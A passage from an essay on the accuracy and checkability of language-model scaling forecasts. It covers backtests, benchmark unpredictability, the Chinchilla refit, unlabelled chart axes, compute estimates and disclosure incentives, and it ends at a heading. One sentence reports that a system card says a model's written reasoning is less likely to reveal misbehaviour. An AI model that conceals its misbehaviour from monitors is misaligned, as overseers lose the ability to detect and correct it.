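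Only the results of the 80 runs would let readers judge the fit. Readers could then leave out the smallest models or try another curve, and see how much the recommendations change. DeepSeek gives its exponents to four decimal places, but without the results readers cannot calculate the margin of error. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), from a European project to build open language models, offers a partial remedy that takes little space. Beside its formula for batch size, it states that the fit used 172 data points and explained 98 percent of the variation, and it reports which terms were statistically significant. Those figures describe how well the formula matches existing runs, so they cannot replace a test on a larger model, but they give readers some idea of how much evidence supports each coefficient.

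## How accurate are scaling forecasts when every result is counted?

Forecasts of loss usually come within a few percent if the researcher picks a suitable curve and does not extrapolate too far. Forecasts of benchmark scores are much less consistent. One set of short-range tests missed by an average of about 2 percentage points, but in another study fewer than half of the tasks followed a nearly linear trend. These figures come from researchers who tested scaling laws on many models or benchmarks and reported both failures and successes. Nearly all of the tests are backtests, so the researchers could see the results while they chose their methods. The models are also far smaller than GPT-4 or the largest Llama 3.

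### Loss: a few percent, with the right curve

Choshen and colleagues collected results from 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. In each family of related models, they set aside the ones with the most parameters, fitted a formula to the rest, and predicted the losses they had set aside. The formula is the one Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, it reads:

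L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

The best forecasts typically missed by about 4 percent of the loss. They could not be expected to do much better, because random starting points alone produce differences of up to 3.5 percent. Naive guesses, which assumed that the large model would do no better than the smaller ones, missed by 18 percent on average. Measured against those guesses, a forecast that misses by 4 percent scores about 0.78 out of 1.

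OpenAI's plot of GPT-4's loss is too coarse to show whether its forecast did better than these public tests or only about as well.

In Pythia, a family of public models from the research group EleutherAI, Choshen and colleagues could make reliable predictions even for a model 34 times as large as the biggest one in the fit. A single odd model sometimes did more harm than a large gap in size. The Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters had an unusual loss, and adding it to the fit made some forecasts worse, although it was closer in size to the target. The researchers tried to detect such models by predicting each one from the others, but this didn't work. A forecaster can easily see which run to drop only after learning the target's loss.

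The errors were much larger when the researchers had less data from the model family they were predicting. In one experiment, they borrowed the effect of model size from another family and used a single smaller model to predict Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT. Their prediction was off by 15 percent when the smaller model had 30 billion parameters, and by 37 percent when it had 8.7 billion.

The choice of curve can matter even more. Zhao and Ren fitted three curves to the five smallest Pythia models (up to 1.4 billion parameters) and predicted the loss of the three largest (up to 12 billion) on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. They repeated this with a second set of Pythia models, whose training data had duplicates removed.

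| Curve | Error on the models in the fit | Error on the larger models | Error on the larger models, duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 4.7% | 22.0% | 22.1% |
| Power law with a floor | 2.7% | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| Five-term curve | 2.1% | 33.4% | 23.3% |

The five-term curve fitted the small models best but predicted the large ones worst. An analyst who chose the closest fit would have missed by a third of the loss, even though the largest model is less than nine times the size of the largest one used in the fit. Zhao and Ren calculated how strongly each fit amplifies noise in the data, which requires only the small models. The five-term curve amplifies noise about 3,000 times as much as the power law with a floor. This check would have ruled out the five-term curve in advance, but not the curve without a floor, which amplifies noise least and still missed by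 22 percent.

Their second backtest uses the training runs behind Chinchilla, and here every curve did well on average. They fitted curves to models with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted 24 larger ones. One of the 24 had a loss above 3.15, the cutoff that Zhao and Ren used to filter out runs that had probably trained too briefly. They report the errors with and without it:

| Curve | Small runs in the fit | Average error, 23 large models | Average error, all 24 |
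|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | All 221 | 1.92% | 1.96% |
| Power law with a floor | 205, without the high losses | 1.34% | 2.34% |
| Quadratic in the logarithms | 205, without the high losses | 0.79% | 1.86% |

Dropping the high-loss runs from the fit appears to improve the forecasts for the 23 models, but it makes the power law less accurate when all 24 are counted. Calculated from the two averages, the trimmed power law's error on the excluded model was about 25 percent, and the untrimmed one's was about 3 percent. Leaving that model out is reasonable if the aim is to forecast well-trained models, but it more than halves the quadratic curve's average error. A reader who saw only the 23-model column could not tell how much the results depended on excluding one model.

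### Tuning, distance and the floor

Poor tuning of the small models may explain part of these errors. Before training a model, a developer chooses settings such as the learning rate, and a bad choice raises the loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size and kept the best, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations, the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

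Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. About 8 percent of random combinations brought the 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of its best loss, compared with 28 percent for a 134-million-parameter model. Four random tries therefore have a 28 percent chance of finding such a combination for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger one. A researcher who makes the same few tries at every size will tend to overestimate the best losses of the smallest models, which distorts the slope of the curve.

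Poor tuning of a fitting run can make a forecast too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on the formula. In the earlier invented example, the three fitting runs had losses of 2.90, 2.55 and 2.30. If poor tuning raises the first to 2.95, the curve with a floor gives a forecast of 1.99 for the target model instead of 1.90, because the improvement seems to be slowing down faster. The curve without a floor gives 1.57 instead of 1.62, because the line through the runs is steeper.

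Long extrapolation is risky even with good tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues drew several independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes and fitted a law to each sample. The laws agreed closely near the data but had very different floors, so they diverged at larger scales. Assumptions about the floor also affected which of two language model designs looked better at large scale. One design stayed ahead at every scale if both had the same floor, but the other appeared to overtake it eventually if each could have its own.

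*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that an error in the exponent matters more the further a forecast extrapolates, and that having to estimate the floor adds further uncertainty. Suppose a curve is exactly right at the largest run used in the fit, but its exponent is wrong by 0.01. At r times that run's compute, the predicted loss above the floor is wrong by a factor of r^0.01, which is about 2 percent for a tenfold extrapolation, 7 percent for a factor of 1,000 and 10 percent for a factor of 10,000. In the invented example, where only 0.225 of the forecast loss lies above the floor, 7 percent is less than 0.02. An error in the floor can easily be larger than that, and in a long extrapolation nearly all of it carries over into the forecast.

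*Predict before you train* (2026) shows how accurate a carefully tuned forecast can be, although its models learn from particle-physics data instead of text. For each of 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, the researchers tried different learning rates and random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. They then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit. All five losses came within 0.7 percent of the forecast, and the average error was 0.26 percent. Because they trained these models after fitting the curve, the test is stronger than an ordinary backtest. It is less clear whether forecasts for language models would be as accurate, because text may be harder to predict across scales.

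### Why benchmark scores are harder

Most researchers accept that loss on training-like text is predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) contrast this with the inconclusive research on particular abilities in a paper whose title asks the question directly: *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on how a model spreads probability across the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40 percent. If the other three options get 20 percent each, the model chooses correctly. If one wrong option gets 50 percent, it chooses wrongly, although its loss on the right answer is the same. A forecast of that loss therefore leaves some uncertainty about the score. Meta's two-step method for Llama 3 can account for this only on average.

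In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often benchmark scores follow a simple trend. They used published results from an earlier project that had trained models of many sizes on several text collections and tested them on 46 tasks. For each task, they compared the models' scores with their loss on held-out text. They counted a task as predictable if the relationship was close to a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss, such as an exponential.

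Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 percent) met this standard. On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend. The tasks came from well-known benchmarks, so the researchers had not chosen them for being unusual.

Lourie, Hu and Cho fitted each line to all the models, including the largest, so their figure of 39 percent is not a success rate for forecasts. A close fit doesn't prove that a line fitted only to the small models would have predicted the large models' scores. Their standard was also strict in one respect, because they counted a task as irregular if its scores followed an S-shaped curve, the shape Meta used for ARC Challenge. They sorted the tasks by the shape of the plots and give no numerical cutoff, so another researcher might have sorted some of them differently.

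Even so, if about two tasks in five follow a clean line, a developer that tests its model on 20 benchmarks can expect about eight that would make a convincing plot in a published forecast. An average over many tasks can also be predictable while hiding the irregular ones. The earlier project reported a nearly straight line for the average error across tasks.

Small changes in the set-up could also alter the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. The RedPajama models seemed to do better for a given loss when loss was measured on held-out text from C4, but the C4 models seemed to do better when it was measured on computer code. This would be a smaller problem for a developer that trains all its models on the same data, since it needs only one measure of loss and does not have to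 compare collections.

Other differences would affect anyone's forecasts. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell irregularly in the first project but followed a smooth trend in the second, which used different models, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores showed a trend only in the first project, because the second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The first project's evaluation software listed wrong answers as correct for one benchmark, so the researchers excluded that benchmark. They stress that their data come from only two projects, and that better methods might make benchmark scores more predictable.

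### A law like GPT-4's, tested on Pythia

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* tests a law modelled on OpenAI's formula for HumanEval. It uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and MATH, the harder set of competition problems. The law is

−log(pass@k) = E + A/C^α

where C is training compute and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems. The researchers repeatedly fitted the law to Pythia models below some compute limit and predicted the most expensive one, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs to train.

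For 1 and 100 attempts on GSM8K, the Pythia forecasts were reliable only when the fit included models with at least about 1/100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models with at least about 1/30 of it. OpenAI extrapolated its HumanEval forecast by a factor of at least 1,000, and a similar law fitted to Pythia would have been unreliable at that distance.

"Reliable" is also a loose term here. With 1 or 100 attempts, the error levelled off at about 10 percent of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. An error of that size puts the forecast at 3.7 or 6.7 percent if the true pass rate is 5 percent, and at about 64 or 70 percent if the true rate is 67 percent.

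The results on MATH were more mixed. The exponent of the compute law was stable over a factor of about 1,000, but some constants in the paper's other laws were less stable than on GSM8K. The researchers say they do not know what determines the difference. The limit of about 100 therefore applies to one benchmark and one family of models, and can't be treated as a general rule.

The test also differs from OpenAI's in several ways:

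| | Pythia backtest | GPT-4 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the fit | Public models, including partly trained copies | OpenAI's own, trained with the same methods as GPT-4 |
| Problems | 128 chosen at random from each benchmark | 23 of medium-low difficulty |
| Quantity | Logarithm of the average pass rate | Average of the logarithms of the pass rates |
| Curve | With a floor | Without a floor |

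Partly trained copies are a convenient source of data, but they may not behave like models that have finished a shorter training run. OpenAI also grouped its problems by difficulty. The researchers suggest that this may improve forecasts, but they didn't test whether it does.

The training data may be the most important difference. For a single attempt at GSM8K, the fitted floor E was about 2. If the logarithms are natural, this implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above about 14 percent. But Krajewski and colleagues included maths problems in their training data, and their larger models solved more than half of GSM8K with at most about twice the compute of the largest Pythia model. The floor therefore describes how Pythia's training recipe scales and is a poor guide to what other models of that size can do.

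### Evidence that benchmark scores are predictable

Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, argue that researchers have been too pessimistic about benchmarks. In their tests, this direct formula did better than a two-step method like Meta's:

−log(Q) = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. It resembles OpenAI's law, but applies to the ordinary accuracy that people usually report. They compared its forecasts with those of a more flexible curve, whose slope can change once. Their paper gives the errors for all 12 benchmarks, in percentage points:

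| Benchmark | Direct formula | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 0.68 | 1.55 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 1.19 | 3.63 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| WebQS (factual questions) | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.71 | 2.93 |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 1.86 | 5.55 |
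| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 2.58 | 0.43 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 2.59 | 4.24 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 2.98 | 1.73 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 5.59 | 8.07 |
| Average | 2.03 | 2.54 |

An average error of 2 points is good, and because the table includes every benchmark, readers can see how much selection would have lowered it. Reporting only SciQ, an easy case on which the models scored about 93 percent, would have made the direct formula look four times as accurate as it was on average. Each of the two curves was more accurate on six benchmarks, and choosing the better one for each benchmark after seeing the results would have cut the average error from 2.0 points to 1.5.

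The main limitation is that no target model used more than 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Krajewski and colleagues also found that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. Their formula also depends on the training data. When they trained models on web text alone, scores on the maths and programming tests were no better than chance, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

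Other researchers have looked for a better method than fitting a simple curve to the small models' scores. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) predicted accuracy on 66 tasks. S-shaped curves gave an average error of 3.6 percent, and a neural network they trained on the records of many public models reduced this to 2.0 percent. The network has no fixed formula, so it can learn that accuracy on some tasks levels off or falls.

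*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) keeps a fitted formula but collects more data from each small model. The researchers test the small models with hints of varying strength and fit one law that relates accuracy to compute and hint strength. They then use the law to predict the larger models' accuracy without hints, and average the forecasts from two ways of giving hints.

Training methods also change over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of public models to estimate the score that only the top 2 percent exceed at each level of compute. When they applied estimates from one period's models to the next period's, the share of models scoring below the estimate was within 2 percentage points of the expected 98 percent on four of six benchmarks. On difficult maths problems, newer models kept exceeding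 the earlier estimates. The study compared models only within the same range of compute, so it tests whether estimates hold over time, not whether they extrapolate to more compute. The maths result suggests that a developer will forecast too low on maths if it relies on models trained with older methods.

### Why developers might do better

Large developers have the compute to tune their small models more thoroughly than the researchers who ran these tests could. If training data grows in step with model size, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues assume, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million, so even trying hundreds of settings on small models uses a small fraction of the final model's compute. Developers can also repeat a run that looks wrong, while researchers who use public models have to take them as they are. Choshen and colleagues mention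 two versions of one Pythia model, trained before and after its makers fixed inconsistencies in their code, whose losses differ by 40 percent.

A developer can keep its data and methods the same from the smallest run to the largest, and it can plan the small runs for the forecast. The Pythia models served many research purposes, but researchers tested the GPT-4-style law on them because no other public family had enough partly trained copies over a wide enough range of compute.

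These advantages should help most with forecasts of loss. For benchmarks, tuning makes small models' results less noisy, but it can't reveal an ability that none of them has yet. Developers also extrapolate much further than the public tests do. OpenAI's largest fitting run for the loss forecast used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The particle-physics models, which gave the best result here for a carefully tuned forecast, extrapolated only about a hundredth as far. A 1 percent error at OpenAI's distance would be much more impressive than the same error in any of the public tests, so a claim of that accuracy needs better evidence than a plotted point close to the forecast line.

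## What can an outsider check today?

Outsiders can check the result of a scaling forecast much more easily than the forecast itself. Anyone with enough hardware can rerun ARC Challenge on Llama 3 to check its score. But nobody outside the four companies can refit a forecast's curve to a full table of the original results, or confirm when the company made the forecast. Google published no numerical forecast for Gemini 1.0, so the Google column below covers only what the company disclosed about the model.

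| Part of the forecast | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | DeepSeek LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | No: only OpenAI's word | No: Meta gives no date | No forecast | No: no known date |
| Fitting runs | Partly: points on two plots | Partly: compute range and plots | No | Partly: compute range and number of runs |
| Curve fit | Partly: formulas, but no fitting method | Partly: type of curve, but no fitting method | No | Partly: formulas for training settings |
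| Target's compute | No | Yes | No | Yes, from its size and data |
| Evaluation set | Partly: the code is private, and HumanEval is public but the list of 23 problems is not | Yes | Yes, for most benchmarks | Apparently not: DeepSeek's own held-out text |
| Final score | Partly: through OpenAI's paid interface | Yes | No | Partly: public benchmarks, but not the loss |

OpenAI writes that it "registered" its HumanEval forecasts before training finished, using only information from before training began. This claim is more definite than Meta's, and OpenAI may well have a dated file that proves it. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check the claim, but other readers have no record to consult.

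### The runs and the fit

To refit a curve, a reader needs the compute and the result of every run. Few papers on scaling laws provide them. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 17 came with model checkpoints or scores. In the survey's table of what each paper released, the Llama 3 and DeepSeek LLM reports are marked "no" for training code, analysis code, checkpoints and scores. So are more than half of the papers, including those by Kaplan and colleagues, Henighan and colleagues, and Hoffmann and colleagues. Meta and DeepSeek were therefore no more secretive about their fitting runs than most of the researchers whose work they built on. The survey does not cover GPT-4 or Gemini.

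Li and colleagues also could not find out how either company fitted its curves. The method would matter even if the results were public, because a fitting program improves on guessed starting values step by step and can settle on a poor answer. They tried five ways of choosing the starting values. Four of the five gave nearly the same law on one set of models, but the laws differed on the models they had trained themselves, where the most thorough search often gave the law furthest from Hoffmann and colleagues' result.

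Readers also need to know which parameters a company counts. Some researchers leave out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. For one set of models, Li and colleagues found that leaving them out substantially changed the scaling law, and that the difference grew with scale. They record that DeepSeek left these parameters out and Meta did not specify whether it counted them.

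### How a numbered plot exposed an error

Hoffmann and colleagues did not release their results either, but four researchers at Epoch AI recovered many of them from a plot, as they describe in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Each dot in the plot represents a model. Its position shows the model's training compute and number of parameters, and its colour shows the model's loss. The researchers converted the page to a format that stores each dot's coordinates and colour. They then used the axis labels to turn coordinates into compute and number of parameters, and the plot's colour scale to turn colours into losses. Because the scale has only 256 colours, they could recover each loss only to within about 0.01. They recovered data for 245 of the more than 400 models that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained.

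They then refitted the Chinchilla formula for loss, leaving out five models with unusually high losses. The new curve fit 90 percent of the results better than the published one did. One cause of the published curve's worse fit was the rounding mentioned earlier. The Chinchilla paper gives β, the exponent for training tokens, as 0.28, but the public source file used to typeset it contains the more precise value 0.2849. For a model with 100 billion training tokens, the rounded exponent makes the formula's data term about 13 percent too large.

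The unrounded curve still fitted worse than the new one. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, explained why on Twitter. His team's program had averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit.

The same mistake explains why the paper's margins of error were far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. The replication's range was about 50 times as wide, and by its estimate, a range as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated their range by refitting the curve to many random samples of their data, but each refit also stopped early, close to where it had started.

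The correction changes forecasts as well as recommendations. The losses below follow from the coefficients in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The second row assumes a model with the same size and token count as the largest Llama 3 model, but trained on the same kind of text as Chinchilla.

| | Published coefficients | Unrounded coefficients | New fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at Chinchilla's size and token count | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
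| Loss at Llama 3's size and token count | 1.82 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The new fit predicts a higher loss than the unrounded coefficients do, by 0.05 for Chinchilla and 0.08 for the larger model. The unrounded coefficients also imply a best ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with 20. The new fit is consistent with 20, but for budgets of 10^26 FLOPs or more it is consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40.

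The researchers could not tell from the recovered plot why the five models they left out had losses up to 70 percent higher than those of other models with similar compute. All five had very little training data for their size. The researchers also had to trust that Hoffmann and colleagues had recorded every loss correctly. Still, a plot with numbered axes was enough for them to find a mistake in one of the most influential papers in the field, two years after it came out. Meta's plots for Llama 3 also have numbered axes, so a patient reader could try the same with them.

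### Axes without numbers

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that one chart plots accuracy against the compute used in training and the other against the compute used to answer the questions, both on logarithmic axes. Neither compute axis has numbers, so a reader cannot tell how much compute any result took. The charts report results rather than forecasts, but they show how missing numbers limit what a reader can check.

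On a logarithmic axis, the position of a point is u = p + q log10(C), where p and q depend on how the designer drew the chart. If the axis has no numbers, the reader knows neither. Suppose a developer plotted loss in this way. Substituting for C in the usual formula, L = aC^b + c, gives

L = k × 10^((b/q)u) + c

where k combines a, b, p and q. As with GPT-4's plot, a reader can estimate the floor c by measuring the curve. But the reader gets only b/q and cannot separate the exponent from the scale of the drawing. The distance between the largest fitting run and the target could represent a factor of 10 or of 10,000.

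| Compute axis | Floor c | Exponent b | Coefficient a | Extrapolation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In FLOPs, as for Llama 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| As a fraction of the target's compute, as for GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Logarithmic without numbers, as for o1 | Yes | No | No | No |

The compute axis on GPT-4's chart is much more informative than the one on o1's charts, although neither shows the actual compute. On the o1 charts, accuracy rises steadily as compute multiplies, but readers cannot tell whether the next ten points of accuracy would take twice the compute or a hundred times as much.

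Readers may not know what kind of compute a chart's axis measures. Reasoning models first learn to predict text and then train further on problems. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had to infer from indirect evidence that one of OpenAI's charts probably counted only the second stage. If the chart had counted both, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with most of the first stage missing. Epoch AI also had no hard information about how much compute the second stage took.

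### Estimating secret compute

When a company withholds a model's training compute, outsiders can try to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, describes three methods.

The most reliable way to estimate a model's training compute is to count operations, usually with the approximation of six FLOPs per parameter per training token. This works for Llama 3, but not for GPT-4 or Gemini 1.0 Ultra, because their sizes and amounts of training data are secret.

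The next method uses the hardware. OpenAI reported that it trained ImageGPT, a 2020 model that generates images, for about 2,500 days of processor time on Nvidia's V100 chips. Each chip can perform up to 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of the maximum. With 86,400 seconds in a day and 30 percent utilisation, the total is

2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOPs

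The *Gemini* report gives only some of these inputs for Ultra. Google names the chip, says it linked groups of 4,096 chips across several data centres, and reports that the largest training job spent 97 percent of its time on useful steps. It doesn't give the total number of chips or how many days training took.

The last method infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve matches the score of the model in question. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. In Epoch AI's test on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

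Epoch AI uses the hardware method to estimate GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs, and a mixture of hardware details and benchmark scores to estimate Gemini 1.0 Ultra's at 5.0 × 10^25. It describes both estimates as low-precision. The last column below applies the three confidence labels from Epoch's documentation to the invented curve from the first section, which forecast a loss of 1.90 at 10^25 FLOPs.

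| Label | True value is probably within a factor of | Typical case | Range of forecast losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The company reports the compute, or the size and data | 1.87 to 1.94 |
| Likely | 10 | An important detail about the hardware is missing | 1.84 to 1.99 |
| Speculative | 31 | Nearly everything comes from second-hand reports | 1.81 to 2.05 |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as its example of a speculative compute estimate. A factor of 31 either way would put GPT-4's compute anywhere from about Chinchilla's to more than Grok 4's. This is a cautious range for a whole category of estimates, and some other outside figures for GPT-4 are close to Epoch AI's. But an outsider who forecasts a loss from such an estimate will struggle to tell whether an error of 0.1 comes from the scaling law or the compute estimate.

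Epoch AI warns researchers not to use compute estimates based on benchmark scores to study how benchmarks depend on compute, because the estimates already depend on an assumed relationship between the two. Inferring Ultra's compute from its scores and then checking whether the scores match that compute would be circular.

### An outsider's forecast of GPT-4

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, an independent forecaster published predictions on a public forum about its training compute, its size and its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Unlike OpenAI's forecasts, these have a date that anyone can check. But after the release, the forecaster couldn't score all of them because OpenAI had disclosed too little about GPT-4.

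He could check the MMLU score. He had predicted 79.4 percent and GPT-4 got 86.4, a miss of 7 points, which he considered fairly accurate. A commenter replied that he had predicted an error rate of about 20 percent when the true one was 13.6, so he expected about one and a half times as many errors as GPT-4 made. His forecast is slightly better than a naive guess that GPT-4 would match the previous record of 75.2 percent. That guess would have missed by 11.2 points, which gives his forecast a score of 0.38 on the scale where 1 is perfect.

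The reason he missed is harder to determine. He assumed GPT-4 would use 5.6 × 10^24 FLOPs, about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. If that estimate is right, using the correct compute might have brought his forecast closer, but if his own figure was right, the method itself was too pessimistic. OpenAI knew the compute, so it could easily have told which explanation was right.

He had also predicted a loss of 1.87 on ordinary text. To check it, he read GPT-4's loss off OpenAI's plot as about 1.2 bits per word, but that plot shows the loss on computer code. He also converted bits to natural-log units the wrong way, getting 1.73 instead of about 0.83. He then estimated the loss from GPT-4's MMLU score instead and got 1.85. But he based this estimate on the same data he had used to predict the MMLU score from the loss, so its agreement with his forecast is partly circular. GPT-4's loss on ordinary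 text remains unknown.

### What released weights allow

Outsiders can sometimes check a model's score without having its weights. Google tested GPT-4 on HellaSwag through OpenAI's paid interface and measured 92.3 percent, while OpenAI had reported 95.3. Google put one worked example in the prompt and OpenAI used ten, so the two results do not conflict. OpenAI also measured its benchmark scores before the fine-tuning that turned the model into an assistant, so a customer may be testing a different version.

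Released weights remove most of these doubts, because an outsider can choose the prompt and run the same version that Meta tested. But an outsider can reproduce only the final score this way, not the forecast, and the released models can't replace Meta's small runs. By Epoch AI's figures, even the smallest of the three Llama 3 models used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, 72 times as much compute as Meta's largest fitting run.

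However, outsiders can run their own backtest with the released models. The table below shows the results of one, under the assumption that the share of wrong answers falls as a power law in compute. The line runs through the two smaller models and extends to the largest, which used about six times as much compute as the middle one. The seven benchmarks are those in the earlier table of Llama 3 scores.

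| Benchmark | Backtest | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 54.6% | 53.8% | +0.8 points |
| ARC Challenge | 97.0% | 96.1% | +0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.2% | 61.6% | +2.6 |
| MBPP | 76.5% | 73.4% | +3.1 |
| SQuAD | 85.0% | 81.8% | +3.2 |
| WinoGrande | 88.0% | 82.2% | +5.8 |
| HumanEval | 70.6% | 61.0% | +9.6 |

This crude method comes within a point on ARC Challenge, the benchmark for which Meta published its forecast. But its predictions are too high on all seven benchmarks, by 3.7 points on average, and on SQuAD, WinoGrande and HumanEval it does worse than assuming no improvement. Part of the HumanEval error may be chance, since that score has a margin of 7.5 points. Meta's method was more sophisticated and had to extrapolate much further, so these errors do not indicate how well it would have done on the other benchmarks. They do show that a method can come close on ARC Challenge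 and still be unreliable elsewhere.

### Is disclosure improving?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Google's by 6. Training compute is among the subjects companies disclose least about.

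Part of the fall may come from the scoring. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the 2025 edition set a higher standard for several disclosures. The list of companies also changed. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. In 2025, 30 percent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before.

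The 2025 index assesses each company's current flagship model, so its scores do not directly rate the reports that contain the forecasts. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the flagships were o3, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek scored 32, although it releases its weights. OpenAI and Google earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

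The 2024 edition did cover GPT-4. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) lists scores of zero for the model's training compute, data size, hardware and development time. A compute figure with one significant digit, such as 5 × 10^25 FLOPs, would have been enough to score on compute. It would also have let the independent forecaster check whether his error came from his compute estimate.

Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the benchmarks it reported. Released weights don't solve this problem, because if a model learned some test questions during training, an outsider who reruns the benchmark will get the same inflated score as the company.

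## Would a failed forecast have been published?

A developer would probably publish a small miss alongside a success, but it has little reason to publish a large one. OpenAI and Meta each mention a miss in their reports on GPT-4 and Llama 3, but neither says how large it was. None of the four companies' reports contains a forecast that clearly failed. A developer may also have no failure to publish, because it can repair a run that falls behind its forecast or drop the model.

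### What a miss would cost

Developers need accurate forecasts to plan their spending, so they have good reason to study their errors. But they can do that without telling anyone outside the company.

The bad news that companies do publish is better evidence of openness. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 missed its forecast on the easiest HumanEval problems, though it could have left this out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model is harder to monitor than the one before it, partly because its written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows a competitor's model ahead on several benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 percent.

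However, those results concern a model that OpenAI was releasing, and outsiders could have discovered some of them. Nobody outside a company can discover a missed forecast unless they know the forecast existed.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published a discouraging forecast after testing how well language models could predict people's film ratings. The typical error fell steadily as the models grew, to 0.94 for the largest, but the best specialised system had an error of 0.82. The researchers extended the trend and calculated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, and concluded that companies were unlikely to use language models this way for several years. This forecast was unwelcome news about one use of the technology, but a failed forecast is more embarrassing because it casts doubt on the forecaster.

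Companies publish scaling forecasts voluntarily. The main transparency rules for large models are about managing risk. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic and systemic risks. A company could do that thoroughly without publishing a predicted loss.

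A large public miss could also make it harder for a company to raise money for its next training run, because investors would have to ask whether the scaling law had stopped working or the company had botched the run. Competitors would learn which approach to avoid without paying for the experiment.

Disclosing a minor miss in a report about a success has almost none of these drawbacks, and may even make the rest of the report more believable. The misses that OpenAI and Meta mention are therefore weak evidence that either company would publish a major failure. In the earlier publication formula, q could be fairly high for small misses and close to zero for large ones.

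### OpenAI's promise to register forecasts

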